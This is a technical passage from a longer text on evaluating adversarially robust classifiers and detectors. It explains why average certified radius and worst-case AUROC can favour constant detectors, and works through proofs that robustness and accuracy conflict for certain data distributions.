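For detectors with two classes, Pfrommer and colleagues balance the error rates before they compare certificates. They choose the threshold at which the true positive and true negative rates are closest. Smoothed detectors have no direct threshold, so the researchers use a binary search to adjust the underlying model until the two rates differ by less than one percentage point. A constant detector can't meet this criterion because one of its rates is 0 and the other is 1. Balancing the error rates makes the comparison fair, but a security team that can tolerate few false alarms would rarely run its detector at that threshold.

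### Average certified radius

The average certified radius (ACR) avoids the choice of a radius. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, define it as

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} R(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{g(x)=y\},$$

so a misclassified input counts as zero. ACR is also the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, because each correctly classified input raises that curve by $1/|S|$ from zero up to its own radius.

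Nandi and colleagues argued that ACR captures the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, because stronger noise increases some radii but also causes errors, which count as radius zero. This reasoning assumes that stronger noise causes more errors, but a constant classifier makes the same errors at any noise level.

They noticed that ACR can mislead when two models differ in clean accuracy. Raising only the test noise from 0.25 to 0.30 lowered one of their networks' clean accuracy from 74.4% to 72.8% but raised its ACR from 0.545 to 0.584. They therefore recommend fixing a clean accuracy before comparing ACRs. This rules out constant classifiers on balanced data, but not on the malware files, where the constant detector has a clean accuracy of 99%.

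Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a constant classifier can exceed any ACR. For every target $M$ and every error probability $\alpha$, some number $N$ of noisy copies per input gives a constant classifier an ACR above $M$ with confidence at least $1-\alpha$. The argument takes three steps:

1. Among $K$ classes, the most common one makes up at least $1/K$ of the test set. Let the classifier always name that class.
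2. On those inputs, all $N$ noisy copies receive the correct answer. If the answer's true probability were $p$, this would happen with probability $p^N$. The lowest $p$ that the certifier cannot rule out satisfies $p^N = \alpha$, so it uses $\alpha^{1/N}$ as its lower bound.
3. Each of these inputs gets the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/N})$, so the ACR is at least $\frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/N})$. As $N$ grows, $\alpha^{1/N}$ approaches 1 and the radius increases without limit.

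The ACR passes $M$ as soon as

$$N > \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln \Phi(MK/\sigma)}.$$

With two classes, $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, a constant classifier needs 301 copies per input for an ACR above 1, about 218,000 for an ACR above 2, and about seven billion for an ACR above 3. The theorem's "any ACR" therefore describes the limit of unlimited copies, and no constant classifier will reach an ACR of 10 in practice at this noise level. The theorem still matters in practice because very few copies can be enough for a constant classifier to beat a useful one.

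Sun and colleagues show this with a balanced test set of two classes, again with $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. The constant classifier labels half of the inputs correctly. The other classifier labels every input correctly, along with 90% of the noisy copies.

| Noisy copies per input | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, useful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
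| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice, although neither classifier has changed. The constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies. The useful classifier could not exceed $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ even with unlimited sampling, and the constant one passes that value at about 1,300 copies.

Certified accuracy shows the difference. With 200 copies, the useful classifier has a certified accuracy of 100% at every radius up to 0.909, while the constant classifier has 50% at every radius up to 1.826. The areas under the two curves are almost equal, but few people would choose the constant classifier.

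Rare positives make the problem much worse. On the malware dataset, a detector that labels every file harmless gets the largest provable radius on 99.01% of inputs, so its ACR is 99.01% of the maximum possible.

Deterministic certificates, which need no sampling, have the same weakness. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) defines a mean certifiable robustness for networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and points out that a constant classifier with an infinite score maximises it for a given class. Under smoothing, only a constant classifier could have an infinite radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that a probability of exactly 1 would require the model to give the same answer everywhere, because Gaussian noise can move an input to any point. That study still uses ACR to estimate how much the radius shrinks when a certifier takes fewer samples.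 ACR is less risky there because the study compares two sample sizes for the same model.

### Easy inputs and hard inputs

The more practical concern is how ACR affects the ranking of real models, since no researcher would submit a constant classifier to a benchmark. Let $p_A$ be the share of noisy copies of an input that the base model classifies correctly. An input adds nothing to ACR until its $p_A$ exceeds one half, but the radius is extremely sensitive to $p_A$ when $p_A$ is near 1. With $\sigma = 1$ and 100,000 copies, raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0, the same gain as raising a different input's $p_A$ from 0 to 0.76.

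Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on smoothing from 2020 to 2024. Ten changed the model or its training and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius. The reviewers then compared several such training methods with plain Gaussian training, which adds noise to the training images. On CIFAR-10, all of the newer methods left more inputs with a $p_A$ near 1, and more with a $p_A$ near 0, than Gaussian training did. They suggest this is like a face-recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns some people's faces.

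The training signal had also shifted towards easy inputs, those with $p_A$ above one half. The size of an example's gradient measures how strongly that example changes the model during training. The average gradient from easy inputs was 0.45 times that from hard ones under Gaussian training, and 4.28 times under CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR in this comparison.

To test whether neglect of hard inputs could explain the progress in ACR, Sun and colleagues deliberately built a method that neglects them. It starts with Gaussian training and, after a warm-up, throws away the training images that the model still finds hard. It then shows the model the easiest remaining images more often and searches for noise that still causes errors on them. At $\sigma = 1$ the method discarded 42% of the training images, and it achieved the highest ACR of all the methods they compared on CIFAR-10:

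| Training method, $\sigma = 1$ | ACR | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At radius 1 | At radius 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 23.8% | 2.3% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 31.0% | 14.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.844 | 42.0% | 31.1% | 16.1% |

On ImageNet the method reproduced between 85% and 97% of the best earlier improvement over Gaussian training, depending on the noise level.

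The discarded images explain only part of the lost accuracy. At the lowest noise level, $\sigma = 0.25$, discarding alone raised ACR from 0.486 to 0.515 and barely changed accuracy, from 81.3% to 81.2%. The search for damaging noise, on its own, raised ACR to 0.537 and cut accuracy to 76.7%. At $\sigma = 1$, each of the two steps lowered accuracy by between four and five percentage points.

The table also shows progress at large radii, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who needs protection at a radius of 2.5 should prefer the newer methods. ACR combines that gain and the loss at small radii into one number, so a reader can't tell from it how many inputs the model fails on.

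They instead use the whole distribution of $p_A$ over the test set, estimated with many copies per input. By this standard, one model beats another only if, for every value $p$ between 0.5 and 1, a larger share of its inputs has a $p_A$ of at least $p$. Often neither model wins. Gaussian training was best for values of $p$ from 0.5 to about 0.65, and the method with the highest ACR was ahead only for high values.

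The distribution also removes the dependence on the number of samples. If an operator can run at most 100 copies per input, accepts an error probability of 1%, and wants a radius of 0.5 with $\sigma = 1$, an input needs a $p_A$ of about 0.81. For one model, 31.6% of test inputs reach that value, which gives its expected certified accuracy without running the model again. For operators with a fixed number of samples, Sun and colleagues recommend the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels.

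On balanced data, a constant classifier is easy to spot in the distribution because its curve is a flat line at 50%. On the malware files, the line would be flat at 99%, above the curve of almost any working detector. The distribution therefore needs to be broken down by class, just as certified accuracy does.

### AUROC from attacked and proven scores

Because AUROC covers all thresholds, its worst-case version needs bounds on the scores themselves, such as those from interval bound propagation. Suppose that the attacker alters only positives, to make them look harmless. The true worst-case score of a positive $x$ is

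$$s^*(x) = \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} s(x+\delta).$$

As with the worst-case loss, an attack limits this minimum from one side and a proof from the other:

$$s_{\text{proven}}(x) \le s^*(x) \le s_{\text{attack}}(x).$$

Lowering a positive's score can never increase AUROC, so the same order holds for the three AUROCs. Bitterwolf and colleagues call the one from attacked scores the adversarial AUC (AAUC) and the one from proven limits the guaranteed AUC (GAUC). Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, write the quantity in between as a worst-case AUC:

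$$\text{GAUC} \le \text{worst-case AUC} \le \text{AAUC}.$$

Both groups use the classifier's confidence as the score. Their attacker tries to raise that score on unfamiliar inputs, so their formulas have a maximum where the one above has a minimum. Reversing the sign of the score turns one version into the other.

Consider four positives with scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and four negatives with scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which form 16 positive-negative pairs. Suppose the best known attack lowers every positive's score by 0.15, the most damaging change possible lowers it by 0.25, and the certifier can prove only that the drop is at most 0.45.

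| | Scores of the positives | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 | 14 of 16 | 0.875 |
| Attack found (AAUC) | 0.75, 0.65, 0.45, 0.25 | 12 of 16 | 0.75 |
| True worst case | 0.65, 0.55, 0.35, 0.15 | 10 of 16 | 0.625 |
| Proven limit (GAUC) | 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, −0.05 | 7 of 16 | 0.4375 |

A better attack would lower the AAUC towards 0.625, and a tighter certifier would raise the GAUC towards it, without any change to the detector. The result also depends on which class the attacker may alter. If an attacker could also raise the negatives' scores by 0.25, the true worst case would fall to 0.375, with ties counting half.

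The gap between the GAUC and the AAUC varies widely. For the certified detector by Meinke and colleagues, it was at most 1.4 percentage points in their main tests. Their attacks also cut the AUC of an earlier defence from 99.6% to 8.6% on one test, although its makers had reported near-perfect results against a larger attack budget. Because attacks are slow, Bitterwolf and colleagues computed each AAUC on at most 1,000 unfamiliar inputs but used the full test sets for the GAUC. Sampling error can therefore put the two numbers in the wrong order when they are very close.

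In all of these versions, the attacker perturbs each input separately and the AUC averages over inputs. One could instead compare the negatives only with the worst positive in the set. Meinke and colleagues reject this version because one badly scored input can bring it close to zero. A detector that withstands every attack on 9,999 of 10,000 malicious files but misses the last one completely would get the same score as a detector that misses all 10,000. Adding more test inputs could only lower the score. A constant detector would keep its usual 0.5, if ties count half, and so would beat nearly every detector in use.

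### Ties

If ties earn half credit, a constant detector has a clean AUC, AAUC and GAUC of 0.5. In the worked example, the informative detector has a GAUC of only 0.4375, although it would score 0.625 in its true worst case. Detectors without useful bounds, such as those with ordinary adversarial training, have a GAUC of 0. If ties earn no credit, the constant detector scores 0 on all three measures.

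In an appendix, Bitterwolf and colleagues define a conservative AUC alongside the standard one. It counts only the pairs in which the familiar input has strictly higher confidence, so ties get no credit. The two definitions agree for every number in their paper because the confidences differed enough. Meinke and colleagues also give ties no credit in their formula.

Giving ties half credit can also make an uninformative bound look useful. Rounding can turn a very high confidence into exactly 100%. Suppose a classifier gives exactly 100% to nine out of ten familiar images, and the certifier can prove only that its confidence on any unfamiliar image is at most 100%, which is true of any classifier. Nine pairs in ten are then ties, so half credit produces a GAUC of 0.45. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn of such cases, and had encountered models whose confidences were indistinguishable because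 of limited numerical precision.

Giving ties no credit identifies detectors that output a constant, but not every useless detector. For example, if a detector's score is the average brightness of an image, an attacker who can change each colour value by at most 0.01 can't move the score by more than 0.01. If positives and negatives have the same range of brightness, the clean AUC is about 0.5 and the GAUC is only slightly lower, with hardly any ties. A GAUC near one half can therefore come from a good detector with loose bounds or from a stable score unrelated to the task, and the clean AUC distinguishes the two cases.

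### Rates at a fixed threshold

A detector with a decent worst-case AUC may still catch nothing at the threshold an operator chooses. Meinke and colleagues tested a classifier of everyday photographs with house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. The clean AUC was 98.3%, and the worst-case AUC was between 53.3% and 54.1%. With the threshold set so that 5% of the familiar photographs raised a false alarm, the detector caught 90.9% of the unaltered house numbers but practically none under attack. They report the result under attack as a false positive rate of 100% because they treat familiar images as the positive class.

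The two results are consistent. After the attack, the classifier was less confident about the typical house number than about roughly half of the familiar photographs, so the AUC was slightly above one half. But the detector flagged only inputs with confidence as low as the bottom 5% of those photographs, and confidence on the attacked house numbers was well above that level. The attacks actually succeeded, so loose bounds can't explain the failure.

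The worked example shows how much the threshold matters. The table lists the detector at two thresholds, together with two constant detectors. The last two columns give the TPR from the proven limits and the TPR under the best known attack, so the true worst-case TPR lies between them.

| Detector | Clean TPR | Clean FPR | Worst-case TPR, proven | Worst-case TPR, attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
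| Threshold 0.50 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Threshold 0.32 | 100% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Always "alarm" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always "harmless" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.32 raises the proven TPR from 0% to 50% and adds no false alarms in this small set. The GAUC is 0.4375 at both thresholds because it does not depend on the threshold. The two constant detectors are easy to recognise because their TPR always equals their FPR.

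A report on a detector should therefore state the clean TPR and FPR, and the worst-case TPR at the same threshold and a named budget. If both an attack and a proof are available, the worst-case TPR should be given as a range. The report should also give the certified share of each class. For positives this is the proven TPR, and for negatives it is the share of harmless inputs that no attacker within the budget can turn into false alarms. For the malware detector with a certified accuracy of 99.01%, the report would then have to give a certified share of 100% for harmless files and 0% for malware.

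## When robustness and accuracy cannot both be had

Clean and worst-case rates show how much accuracy a robust detector has given up, but not whether better training could have kept it. Some researchers argue that the loss often belongs to the data, so that no training method can avoid it. Their argument has three premises:

1. The clean error and the robust error of a rule depend only on the rule, the attacker's budget and the distribution of inputs. One can therefore work out the best rule for each without training anything.
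2. For some distributions, no rule minimises both errors.
3. Real detectors face distributions of this kind.

Premise 1 follows from the definitions of the two risks, and there are proofs of premise 2 for several distributions. Most of the dispute is about whether real data resemble those distributions.

### One score and two overlapping classes

Suppose a detector measures a single number $x$. Within each class, $x$ is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 1 for positives and −1 for negatives. One input in ten is positive, and an attacker can move any input, positive or negative, by up to $\varepsilon < 1$.

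Without an attacker, the detector makes the fewest errors if it raises an alarm wherever positives outnumber negatives:

$$0.1\,e^{-(x-1)^2/2} > 0.9\,e^{-(x+1)^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $2x > \ln 9$, so the best threshold is $\ln 9 / 2 \approx 1.10$.

With an attacker, the worst case lowers every positive by $\varepsilon$ and raises every negative by $\varepsilon$. The means move to $1-\varepsilon$ and $-(1-\varepsilon)$, and the same calculation gives the threshold with the lowest robust error:

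$$\tau_\varepsilon = \frac{\ln 9}{2(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

| Budget | Robust threshold | Clean TPR | Clean FPR | Clean error | Robust error | Robust error if the threshold stays at 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 12% | 0.07% | 8.9% | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| 0.9 | 10.99 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 18.8% |

A detector that always outputs "harmless" has an error of 10% in every row. At a budget of 0.5, the best robust threshold beats this constant detector by only about 0.1 percentage points, and the ordinary threshold does worse than the constant detector under attack. At 0.9, the best robust rule is effectively a constant detector too, since it catches about one clean positive in $10^{23}$.

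The score is still informative. Its clean AUC is $\Phi(\sqrt{2}) = 0.92$ at every budget. Even if the attacker moves both classes, the AUC is 0.76 at a budget of 0.5 and 0.56 at 0.9.

Detection disappears because the error rate counts a missed positive and a false alarm equally, although positives are rare. If a missed positive counted nine times as much as a false alarm, $\ln 9$ would become $\ln 1 = 0$ and the best threshold would be 0 at every budget. The detector would then catch 84% of clean positives with an FPR of 16%. This conflict therefore depends partly on how errors are weighted. It also depends on which examples the attacker can change, because the threshold moves much less if the attacker can change only positives.

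### What the theorem for two classes covers

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, proved that no cleverer rule does better in this setting. Their inputs can have any number of features. The two classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each feature has variance 1, and the features are uncorrelated within a class. If positives make up a share $\pi$ of the inputs and the ℓ-2 budget is smaller than $\|\mu\|_2$, a classifier with the lowest possible robust risk is

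$$\hat y(x) = \text{sign}\Big\{x^\top\mu\,\Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|_2}\Big) - \frac12 \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\Big\}.$$

With a single feature, $\mu = 1$ and $\pi = 0.1$, this is the threshold derived above. The minimum is over all classifiers, so even a deep network with unlimited data could not achieve a lower value.

The proof starts from the region where a classifier gives the wrong answer for a class. The robust error on that class is the probability of the region after expanding it by $\varepsilon$ in every direction. Among all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, half-spaces gain the least probability from this expansion. So for any classifier there is a linear one with no higher clean or robust risk. Shifting the means then gives the best linear classifier.

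When the classes are equally common, the logarithm is zero and the budget no longer affects the decision. The most accurate classifier is then also the most robust, but it may still be fragile. In the one-dimensional example with equal shares, the threshold is 0, the clean error is 15.9%, and the robust error at a budget of 0.5 is 30.9%.

When the classes differ in frequency, the best robust classifier is no longer the best ordinary one, and even a slight imbalance can greatly reduce its clean accuracy. At a budget of 0.9, reducing the share of positives from 50% to 40% moves the robust threshold from 0 to 2.03. The robust rule's clean error rises from 15.9% to 34.0%, while the ordinary rule's falls slightly, to 15.4%. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, derived the general condition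 under which imbalance raises the robust rule's clean error in this way. In the one-dimensional example, the condition holds for budgets above 0.5.

They also showed that, under the ℓ-infinity norm, the classifier with the best clean accuracy can differ from the one with the best robust accuracy even when the classes are equal. If the features are uncorrelated, the two classifiers coincide only when every informative feature has a mean of the same size. Suppose there are two features with variance 1, one with means of ±2 and the other with means of ±0.5, and an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.5. The attacker can cancel the weaker feature, so the robust classifier ignores it, and clean accuracy falls from 98.0% to 97.7%.

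The loss is often this small. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues proved that, for equal classes and small budgets, the loss grows at most with the square of the budget. The one-dimensional example with 10% positives behaves the same way. At a budget of 0.1, the clean error rises only from 7.01% to 7.06%, but the clean TPR falls from 46% to 41%, a drop that is barely visible in the error rate.

### When the robust rule drops a class

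With more than two classes, the most robust classifier can be one that never predicts one of them. Dobriban and colleagues consider three normally distributed classes in a row, with proportions of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. The most accurate classifier assigns an interval around zero to the middle class, but a classifier that never predicts the middle class can have a lower robust risk.

For example, if the means are −1, 0 and 1 and the budget is 0.2, the most accurate rule outputs "middle" for inputs between −0.35 and 0.35.

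| Rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all three classes | 60.2% | 50.7% |
| Never answers "middle" | 58.9% | 55.2% |

An attacker can flip the decision on inputs near either side of a boundary between two classes. Dropping the middle class leaves one boundary instead of two, so an attacker can flip fewer decisions. This gain outweighs getting every middle-class input wrong, even though those inputs make up 30% of the total.

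An attacker can push any point in an interval narrower than $2\varepsilon$ past one of its edges, so such an interval only adds errors under attack. The best middle interval is therefore either wider than $2\varepsilon$ or absent, and a tiny change in the class shares can make it disappear abruptly. Dobriban and colleagues proved this only for rules that divide the line into three intervals, while their two-class theorem covers every classifier.

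### Many weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an example in which robustness and accuracy conflict even without rare classes. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ in 95% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. Each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

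With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so an ordinary classifier should rely on the weak ones.

An ℓ-infinity attacker with a budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift every weak feature against the true label. The average of the weak features then has a mean of $-0.03y$, and its sign matches the label only about 0.1% of the time. In general, such an attacker can move a linear score by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). The weights in this average sum to 1, so the score moves by 0.06, or six standard deviations. A change of 0.06 has little effect on the strong feature, which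 is either 1 or −1.

Combining the features more cleverly does not help. Suppose the strong feature points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. Two situations produce this pattern:

- The input is clean, its label is −1, and the strong feature happens to be wrong. This kind of error affects 5% of clean inputs.
- The label is +1, the strong feature is right, and an attacker has shifted the weak ones. The attacker can do this to the 95% of inputs on which the strong feature is right.

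Because the clean and attacked inputs look the same, a classifier must give both the same answer, and an answer that is correct for the clean input is wrong for the attacked one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. The factor of 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%, the rates at which the strong feature is right and wrong. A clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both.

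The theorem covers every classifier, including one designed with full knowledge of the distribution, so more data would not remove the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in handwritten digits, training ordinary linear classifiers on only the pixels that correlated best with the label. When they added pixels with weaker correlations, accuracy rose and robustness fell. This supports their explanation for linear classifiers, but it doesn't show that deep networks lose accuracy on photographs for the same reason.

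### Classes that lie far apart

Mangal and colleagues object that in this distribution two natural inputs can be arbitrarily close, or even identical, and still have different labels. They argue that robustness presupposes that a small change to an input does not change its true label, so one should not expect robustness where it can.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that the conflict disappears when the classes are far enough apart. Let $X^+$ and $X^-$ be the sets of all possible positives and negatives, and suppose that every positive is at least $2r$ from every negative. Define

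$$f(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, X^-) - \text{dist}(x, X^+)}{2r},$$

and raise an alarm when $f(x)$ is positive, that is, when $x$ is closer to the positives. A clean positive is at distance 0 from $X^+$ and at least $2r$ from $X^-$. If an attacker moves it by $\varepsilon < r$, it is at most $\varepsilon$ from $X^+$ and still at least $2r - \varepsilon$ from $X^-$, which is the larger distance. The alarm stays on. The same reasoning holds for negatives, so the rule is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

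To see whether real images meet this condition, Yang and colleagues measured ℓ-infinity distances in four datasets, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
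| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All of these distances are more than twice the budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict on such images is not intrinsic, but they concede that distances in a sample prove nothing about the whole distribution.

This concession matters more than they suggest, because the weak-feature distribution would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs from different classes almost always differ greatly in at least one feature. Even among 100 million such pairs, the closest would typically be more than 4 apart, whereas twice the budget is 0.12. Yet no classifier for this distribution can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust. A rule built from the distances to the sampled points would classify those points perfectly but fail on new ones. The measurements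 are therefore only weak evidence that an accurate and robust classifier of photographs exists.

Separation is also a stronger condition than is needed to avoid a conflict between robustness and accuracy. Mangal and colleagues write that without it there is always an inherent trade-off, but two equally common normal distributions are a counterexample under the ℓ-2 norm. They overlap, yet one classifier minimises both the standard and the robust risk. Overlap does guarantee that some inputs cannot be classified both correctly and robustly.

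The classes probably overlap for some detectors and not for others. Developers train image generators to produce pictures that look like photographs, so real and synthetic images may become more alike as the generators improve.

### Losses that come from training, data or the model

Training may fail to find an accurate and robust rule even where one exists. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' ordinary network classified 93.8% of clean test images correctly and none under attack. Their adversarially trained network classified 83.5% of clean test images correctly and 43.5% under attack. On its own training images, it reached 99.8% and about 93%, so its robustness did not fully carry over to new images.

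Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced this gap. Yang and colleagues added it to TRADES, a loss that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack. On the house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. Because both rose, the original network cannot have been at a limit where improving one would require lowering the other. The attack was a short run of projected gradient descent, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

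More data can also help, because a robust boundary is harder to find than an accurate one. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) illustrates this with two classes that are exactly $2r$ apart and that a straight boundary can separate. Many straight boundaries classify every input correctly, but only one stays at least $r$ away from both classes. To find it, a learner needs examples close to the facing edges of the classes, and it needs more of them as the number of features grows.

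A model can also be too small to fit noisy training data closely and remain robust. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness by the average distance from inputs to a classifier's decision boundary, and studies classifiers that fit noisy training data better than any classifier in their family can fit new data. Under certain assumptions about the inputs, such a classifier can keep a large average distance only if it has at least on the order of $nd$ parameters, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ the number of features. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 colour values each, that is about 150 million parameters. The number could be much lower if photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. A model with enough parameters may still be fragile.

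Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compared the boundary of the most robust classifier with that of the most accurate one when the model can take any shape. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the most accurate boundary is smooth. The one-dimensional example fits this result, since the threshold moves by 0.011 at a budget of 0.01.

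Morris and colleagues contrast their result with that of Tsipras and colleagues, which they describe as a theorem about linear classifiers. The original theorem covers all classifiers, so it also applies to more flexible models. The two results can both hold because the constant depends on the distribution, and a small shift of the boundary can greatly reduce accuracy if many inputs lie close to it. Morris and colleagues also extend their bound to finite training sets, but the required number of examples grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten features and a budget of 0.1, that number is on the order of $10^{15}$ or more, so the bound gives little assurance about detectors in practice.

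### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With few training examples, adversarial training can make a classifier less accurate even under the attack used in training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved this for linear classifiers and attacks that directly weaken the feature that identifies the class. In their model, that feature is $+r/2$ or $-r/2$, and its sign always matches the label. The other features are random noise and outnumber the training examples. The attacker can change only the informative feature, by less than $r/2$, so a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists.

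Standard training on such data converges to the boundary with the widest margin around the training examples. Adversarial training does the same after moving every example towards the other class. The informative feature now separates the examples less well, while the noise still separates them by chance, as it always can when there are more features than examples. The classifier therefore shifts weight from the informative feature to the noise. Attacks then change the classifier's answers less often, but the classifier makes many more mistakes on clean inputs.

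Robust error can be much higher after adversarial training than after ordinary training. With 1,000 features, 50 examples, $r = 12$ and an attack budget of 4.5, the formula gives a robust error of roughly 2% after ordinary training and roughly 30% after adversarial training against the same budget.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in images. In one experiment, a network had to tell water birds from land birds while an attacker darkened or brightened the bird but left the background unchanged. Adversarial training raised the robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. A similar reversal occurred when the attacker placed small black masks on CIFAR-10 photographs. Stopping the training early did not prevent the harm, and searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training made it worse.

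Small datasets do not always have this effect. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training with ℓ-2 perturbations improved clean accuracy on handwritten digits when examples were scarce, and reduced it only when there were many. Faint changes spread over a digit leave most of its shape intact, so learning to ignore them helps the classifier. The attacks that Clarysse and colleagues studied instead remove part of the evidence for the correct class. A detector of a new threat may face both difficulties, because its developers have few examples and attackers try to hide the feature that reveals the threat.

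## Why robust training can end in a constant output

Robust training sometimes does worse than lower a detector's accuracy. It can collapse, leaving a detector that gives every input nearly the same score. There are three possible causes:

- The constant is the true optimum, because the attacker's budget is large enough to erase the difference between the classes.
- A working detector exists, but the proven bound on its loss is so loose that a constant looks better.
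- A working detector exists and has a lower loss, but the optimisation gets stuck before reaching it.

The remedy depends on why the output is constant. If a constant is the true optimum, better optimisation can't help, but a smaller perturbation budget or different features might.

### When a constant minimises the robust loss

A linear detector with two equally common classes is simple enough for a proof. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let the inputs have mean $\mu$ for positives and $-\mu$ for negatives. The score is $s(x) = w\cdot x + b$, and the loss is the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-y\,s(x)})$. An ℓ-infinity attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can lower $y\,s(x)$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The robust loss is therefore

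$$L(w,b) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\big(1 + e^{-y(w\cdot x + b) + \varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)\Big].$$

Three steps show that a constant minimises it when the budget is at least the largest absolute entry of $\mu$:

1. The function $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$ is convex in $m$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so $L(w,b) \ge \ln(1 + e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - w\cdot\mu})$. The offset $b$ cancels because the classes are equally common.
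2. The product $w\cdot\mu$ is at most the largest absolute entry of $\mu$ times $\|w\|_1$, and hence at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The exponent therefore can't be negative.
3. The loss is then at least $\ln(1 + e^0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$. A detector with $w = 0$ and $b = 0$ has exactly this loss.

In a simple example, each input has 10,000 features, each with a mean of 0.02 for positives and −0.02 for negatives, and independent normal noise of variance 1. A detector that averages the features is right on 97.7% of clean inputs. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can reverse the sign of every feature's mean. The averaging detector's accuracy then falls to 13%, and the detector with the lowest robust loss is one that gives every input the same output.

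A deep network could not do better here, because the attacker can subtract $\mu$ from every positive and add it to every negative, leaving noise with the same distribution in both classes. No detector can then tell the classes apart, and by convexity the loss is again at least $\ln 2$. Unlike the Gaussian examples with rare positives, this one doesn't require class imbalance.

At budgets below 0.02, the constant is not optimal, because some nonzero weights always have a lower robust loss. The averaging detector has a robust accuracy of 95% at a budget of 1/255 and 67% at 4/255, but at 4/255 its lowest possible robust loss is about 0.61, not far below the constant's loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The example shows that a constant can be optimal, but real pictures have correlated features of unequal strength, so it does not show that a constant is optimal for any particular detector.

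### When loose bounds make a constant look best

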